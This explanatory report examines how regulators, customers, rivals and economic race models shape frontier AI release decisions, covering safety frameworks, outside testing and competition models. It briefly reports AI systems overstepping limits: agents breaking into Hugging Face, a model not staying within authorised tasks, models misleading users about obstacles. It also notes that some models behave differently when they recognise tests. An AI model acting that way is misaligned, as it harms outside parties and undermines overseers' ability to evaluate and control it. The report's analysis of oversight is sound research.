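# How outside review and competition affect decisions to release frontier AI models

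## Who can challenge a frontier model release, and at what point

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company decides for itself whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. This release decision covers use inside the company as well as sale to the public.

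A frontier model release affects people far beyond the company. A model that can find unknown software flaws may help a hospital's security staff, but it may also help someone break into the hospital, which may never have dealt with the developer. Regulators, customers and rival developers can all push back. It is unclear whether their pressure makes release decisions more careful, and the answer depends partly on when they apply it. In the United States, no federal law yet requires an outside check before release. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) explains that federal safeguards are largely voluntary. Congress has not passed the bills that would require evaluation before deployment.

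### From training to withdrawal

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident handling. Other developers' stages differ in the details.

During research, the model is still being trained, in closed computing environments meant to isolate it from other systems. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, that documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI treats this as a goal and does not claim to have reached it. Outsiders see the training stage only by invitation. In November 2026,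 OpenAI invited four evaluation organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as IT Pro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR is to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is to analyse models while they train.

The next stage is internal deployment, when a developer uses its own model, often before any public release. Developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* A year earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had described governance of the practice as apparently absent. This stage matters because the model can already have broad access. OpenAI's staff can connect it to the wider internet and the company's Slack channels, code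 and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Some regulators now require reports on internal use, but customers and rivals cannot observe it.

Safety tests run alongside this stage, and their results determine much of what follows. The results are judged against the developer's safety framework, which is its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these frameworks also commonly cover when the developer will test and under what conditions it will halt development.

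Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs tests that stand in for dangerous abilities, with score levels fixed in advance. A score above the level is a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI then weighs other evidence, such as experts' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and reaches what it calls a holistic judgment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company judged that its Astra model had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, given suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security holes and develop attacks on a wide range of hardened targets without human direction. That finding required stronger safeguards.

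An outside tester can intervene at this point if the developer agrees. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models on that basis. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Testing has limits even when the developer is willing and the tester is skilled. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, and that some models recognise when they are being tested. In one of OpenAI's studies, certain models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests were still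 somewhat useful for comparing models.

No outsider has a vote on whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until safeguards reduce it enough, but the company itself judges what is acceptable. This procedure may change, since OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. At other developers, it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which studied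 the frameworks of twelve developers.

A developer that decides to release a model may do so in stages, giving access first to a small group and widening it later. OpenAI began doing this with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. The first customers use the model in their own work. At general release everyone else can use it too, including rivals and independent researchers, who can test it without asking the developer's permission.

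When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, sometimes called a model card, which reports the tests it ran and their results. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2, for example, cover whether the model gets around restrictions, misleads users about obstacles or exceeds its permissions.

Withdrawing a model after release is the last chance to intervene. OpenAI lists user feedback, employees' warnings, regulators' notices and press reports among the ways it may learn of an incident. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then restrict it or switch it off. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies other people hold.

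### What regulators, customers and rivals hold

In the United States, most of regulators' legal power works after the fact. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The state can also sue, as it did in November 2026, citing a July breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

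Regulators lack the means to do much at an earlier stage. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the federal testing centre, CAISSI, has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House has drawn up rules for reviewing frontier models but had not published them by early September 2026. Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the large companies had read them. Outsiders cannot easily complain that a review was lax if they do not know what it was supposed to contain.

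Customers have leverage over a developer because they can stop buying its models. OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and much of the growth followed the release of GPT-5.6 five weeks earlier, according to unnamed sources in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). But customers generally get a say only once a model is on sale, and they have most reason to complain about failures that hurt them. They are less suited to catching external harm, which is harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers. For example, a bank that buys a coding model will notice if it deletes files, but has less reason to notice if the same model helps a stranger attack someone else's network.

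A rival developer can challenge a release by launching a stronger model or by criticising the release's safety claims. When OpenAI launched Astra, it claimed the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and a claim like that puts pressure on the other company's next launch. Stelling and colleagues found that both companies' 2025 safety frameworks let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's framework allowed it to consider lower safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Criticism can push a developer towards stronger safeguards, since rivals have the expertise to spot a weak safety claim and a commercial reason to publicise it, but they seldom have access to the model before release.

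All these challenges work by revealing information or changing the developer's incentives. A test, a complaint or a lawsuit can reveal a fault that the developer had missed or kept quiet. A challenge can also change what the developer gains by waiting. Delaying a release avoids some harm, but the developer would have paid for only part of that harm, and by waiting it gives up sales and perhaps its lead.

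If only a quarter of the $16 billion rise that ETV Bharat reported for OpenAI came from GPT-5.6, a week's delay would have postponed about $77 million in sales, or $11 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a tenth of that daily amount. The comparison is crude, because delayed sales are not always lost and a lawsuit or scandal can cost far more than a fine. Still, it suggests why a developer could learn of a problem and release the model anyway.

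Effects on information and incentives can also work against each other. A rival's launch adds pressure to release without revealing anything about the developer's own model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies heavily on information. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach. A rule that held every developer to the same delay would change incentives, since no company would fall behind its rivals by waiting. That may be partly why the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic ask for tighter rules while citing their own voluntary pauses, as *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports. Established companies can also have more self-interested reasons for wanting rules.

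### What counts as more careful

Developers all describe themselves as careful, and the easiest way for outsiders to check is to count how much time testers get with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The paper argues that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

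The same authors sort testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives a full view and lets the tester retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it puts the developer's secrets at some risk.

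| Sign of care | What an observer can look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | Working days between the testers' first access and the release | The developer may go on changing the model, so that testers examine a different version from the one on sale |
| Outside testers' access | Black-box, grey-box or white-box; what testers may publish | Deep access achieves little if the developer picks the questions |
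| Limits on who gets the model | Size of the first group, and what evidence precedes each widening | A shortage of computing power also produces a small first group |
| Releases withheld or reversed | Announced delays, cancellations and withdrawals, with reasons | A disappointing product can look like a cautious decision, and many cancellations stay private |
| Harm afterwards | Incidents, losses and injuries that investigators trace to the model | Severe harm is rare and may come late; better detection raises the count |

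None of these is enough alone. A decision to withhold a model is more persuasive when the developer gives a specific reason. OpenAI did so when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The harm that follows a release matters most, but a developer can make a reckless decision and, by luck, cause no harm.

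The number of safety documents is a much worse measure, because all twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied had published a framework and would rank equally. The frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. (Anthropic, which scored highest, has since replaced the version assessed.) Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left the developers free to do almost anything at the points that mattered.

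Even these scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. A company with sound but unpublished practices would score badly if its framework lacked detail. Companies also produce more documents for reasons that have little to do with how careful they are. OpenAI now has two overlapping frameworks because it wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and Europe and kept the older one for its own approach.

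### When a review happens, and who argues in it

A periodic review follows a schedule, while an event-triggered review starts with a release, an incident or a crossed capability threshold. Some developers combine the two when scheduling their own tests. Anthropic's 2025 framework used fixed intervals and growth in computing power, and the South Korean company Naver planned to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on this point.

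An event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it, and when the event is a crossed threshold, the developer's own tests usually detect it. Reviews scheduled for fixed dates don't depend on anyone detecting an event. They can also catch a model that has become more capable since its release. OpenAI allows for such gains by treating a single round of tests as a lower bound on what better tools and techniques may later draw out of a model. The drawback is that a scheduled review may come months after a risky launch.

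Who takes part in a review matters as much as when it happens. In routine reporting, the developer sends a document to a regulator or the public, and nobody has to respond. In a contested review, someone with access and a reason to disagree argues against the developer's case before the release decision. A system card is not a contested review, since it is normally published after that decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has access and meets before the decision, but its members are leaders of the company whose product they are judging.

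Embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, comes closer. OpenAI's four evaluators are to see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and to talk with the engineers responsible. This access does not by itself give them a say before a release. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. The Associated Press points out that developers can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

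## How rivalry changes a developer's incentive to wait

Competition can encourage a developer to release a system sooner, because waiting could let a rival overtake it, or to delay, because customers dissatisfied with a rushed release can switch to a rival. Economic models of AI races mostly cover the risk of being overtaken. They focus more on the pace of development than on the timing of individual releases, but both involve much the same choice between moving ahead now and waiting for safety work to catch up.

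### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures enmity between teams, and when e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

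Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth the safety level s times the enmity e, so the team gains εse/μ from the cut. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n when there are n teams. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

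"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which AI teams can move faster by skipping safety precautions. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions) without knowing how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose the largest possible gap in capability gives the same lead as skipping all precautions, and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions.

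Surprisingly, the risk in the model's first two-team example rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows the other's capability. The leading team can then see how close the runner-up is, and it cuts safety to stay in front if the gap is small. This suggests that more openness about developers' progress could increase risk, but the model's teams choose only once, so they can't see a rival speeding up and respond. When rivals can respond, openness can reduce risk instead.

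### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race among three developers. The race starts with the first AI model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each developer decides only how much to put into capability research.

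In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. Going slower lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means everyone spends longer living with models that are already dangerous. Under Gan's main assumptions, the benefit of the extra research is larger, so a month of delay usually lowers the total hazard. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add danger, and neither competing developers nor an industry acting together would slow down.

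Gan then uses the model to calculate the hurdle, which is how much hazard a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. If all three developers slow down under a common rule, none falls behind the others. The only cost is that profits arrive a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25%. The developers would therefore jointly accept any month of delay that removes at least that much hazard.

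A developer deciding alone loses more from a month's delay than it would under the common rule, because waiting also reduces its chance of winning the commercial reward for leading. Gan puts this extra loss at 2.5%, which brings the total to 2.75%. Slowing alone also removes only a third as much hazard as all three developers slowing together, since the other two carry on. To justify waiting alone, a month's delay by all three would therefore have to be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the 0.25% required under the common rule.

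The competing developer's hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's values, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25%. Of that total, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the hazard externality (each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the others), and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. At this value of κ, a year's head start over two otherwise equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from a third to 55%.

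| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power in capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing, a head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three developers, a head start worth nothing | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
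| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Developers wait 18 months when racing and 69 months under a common rule. That rule nearly stops capability research, and progress continues largely because computing power in the model doubles every six months. A government that could impose only a one-year delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, a much smaller benefit than the common rule's.

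All of these figures depend on scenario assumptions, and none is an estimate of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so, so the racing speed is an input to the model. Gan uses the model to work out what that speed implies about the developers' motives and how much the speed would differ under a common rule.

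The relative weight of those motives depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. When that chance is 75%, removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%, because each force magnifies the other. The contest's average contribution is therefore 65%. When Gan reduced the chance of catastrophe to 25%, that average fell to 44%. The hurdle for a competing developer also fell, to 1.7% a month, but it was still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule.

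If the danger of a race at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed behaviour. Developers in the model would still not be cautious, because impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to take them past the 50% share without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, report medians of 5% to 10%, but they do not ask about a race at full speed, where one would expect a higher figure.

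Gan lists further limits of the model. Developers start out level and cannot change their research share during the race. Their payoffs exclude revenue from customers. Computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the developers do, and Gan leaves foreign access to published findings for other work. The common rule also serves only the developers' joint profits. It leaves out the benefits to consumers and the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else, so it may not set the pace society would choose.

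### More rivals, and one that holds back

In the main version of Gan's model, each developer races harder as more developers join. Each new developer is another competitor to beat. It also leaves the others responsible for a smaller share of the danger, because this version divides a fixed amount of danger among all developers. If each developer instead adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one developer to five.

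Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. They divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas Gan gives each new developer its own computing power. As the number of firms grows, each one devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety.

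They also identify a critical market size beyond which firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This might be why a company's leaders can warn about AI and ask for common rules while spending heavily to build it.

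In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes the outcome more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may make development safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could then make development less safe. Mergers can help in some of the model's cases, but they would also leave unhappy customers with fewer alternatives.

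The two models differ somewhat on how rivals respond when one developer slows down. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that commits convincingly to a slower pace should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is relatively small. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is exactly at the threshold between these two cases, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown by one developer.

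If one developer drastically cuts capability research, to the common rule's 0.06% of its computing power, the other two respond weakly, reducing theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. The developer that cuts its research also lowers its own odds of winning. A joint promise without enforcement does no better, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

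### Audits and open publication

Gan finds that outside review under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, would lower the danger of a race without slowing developers down. If audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the additional safety research would make it less risky for each developer to go faster, and the share going to capability research would rise from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if developers also followed a common rule on speed.

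Audits might instead make safety research more productive. Developers would again speed up, which would offset 26% to 34% of the benefit in the cases Gan calculated. In both versions, a developer gains about as much as before from being first.

This result is about audits that cannot delay a developer. Gan doesn't model how auditors work, what they find or whether a developer loses customers after a bad report. A reviewer that could delay releases would be closer to Gan's common rule if it could delay every developer on the same terms, and closer to unilateral restraint if it could delay only the developer that had invited it.

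Gan finds that open publication would slow the race much more. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also move all the others forward, so each would have to consider all the danger its research added. The industry would then settle at the same pace as under the common rule.

In practice, publication would fall well short of this. A delay before publishing gives the publisher a head start, developers can keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Letting an auditor check how much computing power goes into safety would not have the same effect, because rivals would learn nothing they could use.

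### When two rivals can keep to a slower pace

In Gan's model, developers choose once and stick to their choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms could slow down without a government rule if they can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or in society's readiness, rises at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a catastrophe that would end all their profits.

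The firms can race, with both always going at full speed. They can also pace: the leader waits if it is not too far above the threshold, the follower catches up, and the two then advance together as safety improves. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by departing from it.

A hypothetical example shows what decides between them. One unit of capability is what a firm gains in a month at full speed. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by about 10% (α = 0.10), and each unit of its rival's lowers them by about 6% (β = 0.06). Safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5). The hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold.

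Profits grow by 4% a month if both firms race and by 2% if both pace. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's monthly growth by 2 percentage points, and it is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of at least that size. This is the paper's lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races loses more, because it gives up half of the 10% growth from its own capability and still suffers the full effect of its rival's. The upper cutoff is this larger loss, (1 − g)α, or 5 percentage points a month.

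The two cutoffs produce three regions:

- Below 2% a month, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps level firms pacing permanently.
- From 2% to 5%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

These are high levels of danger. A hazard of 2% a month amounts to a 21% chance of disaster in a year, and 5% a month amounts to 45%. Firms that believed the monthly hazard was 1% would race. The example also requires firms to discount future profits by more than 4% a month, because the model's values would otherwise be infinite. Gan's developers are far more patient, so the two sets of numbers should not be combined.

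The middle region is perhaps the most relevant to outside review. At a hazard of 3%, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down, because a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. Changing those expectations, for example through a commitment that the rival could verify, might therefore be enough to change the outcome without a fine or subsidy.

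Faster safety progress also helps, because pacing then slows growth less. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.8% and 2%. But if safety is already far behind, waiting for it takes so long that the leader prefers to race forever, even if the two firms could have paced from the beginning.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

A firm can respond to a rival only if it knows what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to allow for internal deployment by keeping a firm's new capability hidden for a fixed period before its public release. During that period, the firm can secretly go at full speed while its rival continues to pace itself.

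With the same invented numbers and a six-month lag, the cheating firm builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival then races too but can't catch up. As long as no disaster occurs, the cheating firm's profits stay about 20% higher than if the two were level.

Pacing can survive a longer lag when the danger is greater. If the firms discount profits by 5% a month and the hazard is 3%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about 12 months. The limit falls to less than six months at a hazard of 2.5%, and at 2% pacing cannot survive any lag. At 5% or above, it can survive a lag of any length.

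Openness therefore helps here, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it made matters worse, because here the two firms can react to each other. A leader is tempted to cut corners when it sees a rival close behind, but it has less reason to accelerate if it knows the rival will soon notice and respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag before rivals notice by tracking internal research. This would work only if the information reached rivals quickly. If METR saw that OpenAI had sped up but Anthropic didn't find out for a year, Anthropic would be no better placed to respond.

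In the extension, a model creates risk only after its release, but in practice a model with broad access inside the company could cause harm before then.

### An experiment with paired competitors

All these models assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

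In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned the player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points. If they were tied, they split the prize.

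The more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the task. For a winner who had chosen it every time, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict how often they chose unsafe development. The 10% group, added later, behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports more unsafe play in the higher-risk groups, while the discussion and the regression estimates point to less.

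The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis done after these results. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was 0.863 in a simpler regression and 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the fullest one. The second figure means that, for a player who had just played safe in a roughly level race, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

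This pattern is weaker in the statistical model the researchers planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. The coefficient in that model was 0.282, which was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to opponents may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). But the coefficient was smaller and not significant in the version that left out players' first-round choices (−0.238, p = 0.113). The effect of a lead also depended on the previous round. When the player had chosen unsafely and the opponent safely, the estimates imply that a lead made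 another unsafe choice slightly more likely, which fits poorly with a simple fear of falling behind.

The researchers also built a small evolutionary model, in which more profitable strategies spread through a population. Two of its four strategies copied the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The model reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but the match was best with a lot of random behaviour and only weak pressure towards the more profitable strategies.

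The experiment cannot show that competition itself makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group without competitors. The players were also members of the public with small sums at stake, and the setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. A developer whose failures mostly hurt others would presumably have less reason to hold back. Still, the result on opponents' moves gives some support to the idea that people respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own.

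### When rivals reward safety

In all of the race models, a developer gains no extra business by being safer than its rivals. This would be a strange assumption in ordinary markets, where a company whose product fails can lose customers to a competitor with a more reliable one.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI and argues that, for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in safety. Much of that investment is hard to separate from improving the product. A developer that stops its coding model from deleting files makes it both safer and easier to sell. The pressure to be first can even produce too much safety research, if that research brings better returns than other kinds.

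*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives this view some support. In its formal model, a provider's safety work benefits downstream firms, which also invest in safety and compete with one another. These firms invest more in safety when they compete on it than when they don't. But stronger competition between them also reduces their profits, which can leave less money for safety overall.

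The two sides disagree mainly about whether customers can tell how safe a developer is and will switch developers because of it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that developers have a profit motive for safety only if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, and warns that racing may distort even that motive. Developers in Gan's model have no such motive, because only their arrival dates affect who wins the prize.

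Gan's figures depend on how decisive a head start is assumed to be. If it were half as decisive, the three developers would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. A head start might count for less if customers could easily switch to a later model (Gan's example) or were willing to wait for a safer one. If switching were difficult, a head start would count for more, because the first developer to sign up customers could keep them.

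Customers provide this pressure mainly over failures that hurt them. The race models better describe a developer's incentives around harm to other people, so the same company could be careful about one kind of failure and careless about the other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction. It is optimistic about ordinary accidents but argues that frontier developers are neglecting the research needed to investigate and prevent rare catastrophes.

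## What customers, insurers and investors can enforce

Customers punish a careless supplier mainly by buying less from it. Whether this makes a developer more careful depends on how much those future sales are worth compared with what it saves by taking less care now. Insurers and investors also have money at stake, and an insurer may have to pay for harm to people who aren't the developer's customers.

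### Reputation as a penalty

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modeled a market in which no court enforces promises about quality and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but they tell each other what they find afterwards, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its customers.

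Even then, firms may cheat. If competition has driven the price down to the cost of making a good product, a firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It does better by selling a poor product once at the price of a good one. Buyers who expect this will pay only what a poor product is worth, and good products disappear from the market. To prevent this, the price has to stay far enough above cost that a firm would lose more in future profit than it gains by cheating.

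Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how far. (The journal version is *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983).) Suppose a firm sells one unit per period at price p. Careful supply costs c_H, careless supply costs c_L, and the interest rate per period is r. A firm that is always careful earns p − c_H in every period, and the present value of those profits is (p − c_H)(1 + r)/r. A firm that turns careless earns p − c_L once. Its customers then find out and pay no more than c_L from then on, so it makes no further profit. Care pays at least as well as carelessness when

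(p − c_H)(1 + r)/r ≥ p − c_L,

which simplifies to

p ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L).

If careful supply costs 60, careless supply costs 50 and the interest rate is 10%, the price must be at least 61 for care to be as profitable as carelessness. At that price, a careful firm earns 1 per period, which is worth 11 today, and a careless firm earns 61 − 50 = 11 once. At a price of 60.50, the careful firm's profits would be worth only 5.50 today, while carelessness would bring in 10.50.

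The calculation assumes that buyers notice the failure, suffer from it and can leave. A margin of 1 is enough in this example because they notice after a single period. Shapiro also works out what happens when they learn more slowly, or when a fault is hard to detect even after purchase, as with many safety features. The required price rises quickly:

| When buyers learn of careless supply | Lowest price at which care pays |
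|---|---|
| After one period | 61 |
| After five periods | 66.10 |
| With a 10% chance in each period | 70 |
| With a 1% chance in each period | 160 |
| Never, or they learn but do not mind | No price is high enough |

Switching costs weaken the penalty too, because some customers stay after they discover the problem.

A minimum standard can make reputation work better. If a rule raised the cost of the cheapest legal product from 50 to 55, a firm would save less by being careless, and a price of 60.50 would be enough to deter carelessness. Shapiro notes that such a rule also removes products that some buyers would have chosen for their low price.

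Strong price competition among AI developers can weaken customers' influence. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that prices for processing text with AI have fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Costs have also fallen, so this doesn't show that profit margins have shrunk. But if competition did eliminate the margin, a developer would have little to lose when customers left, even if they could easily spot a fault.

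How much a developer stands to lose from a damaged reputation depends on its margin over the costs it could still avoid or recover. It can't recover what it spent training a model, so when a customer leaves, it loses nearly all of that customer's revenue beyond the expense of running the model. Its reputation is therefore worth more than its accounting profit would suggest.

### Business customers and the developer upstream

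Many people use a frontier model through another company's product. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models this supply chain with one developer and several competing companies that build its model into what they sell. In one example, the companies are travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the developer bears none of that loss directly.

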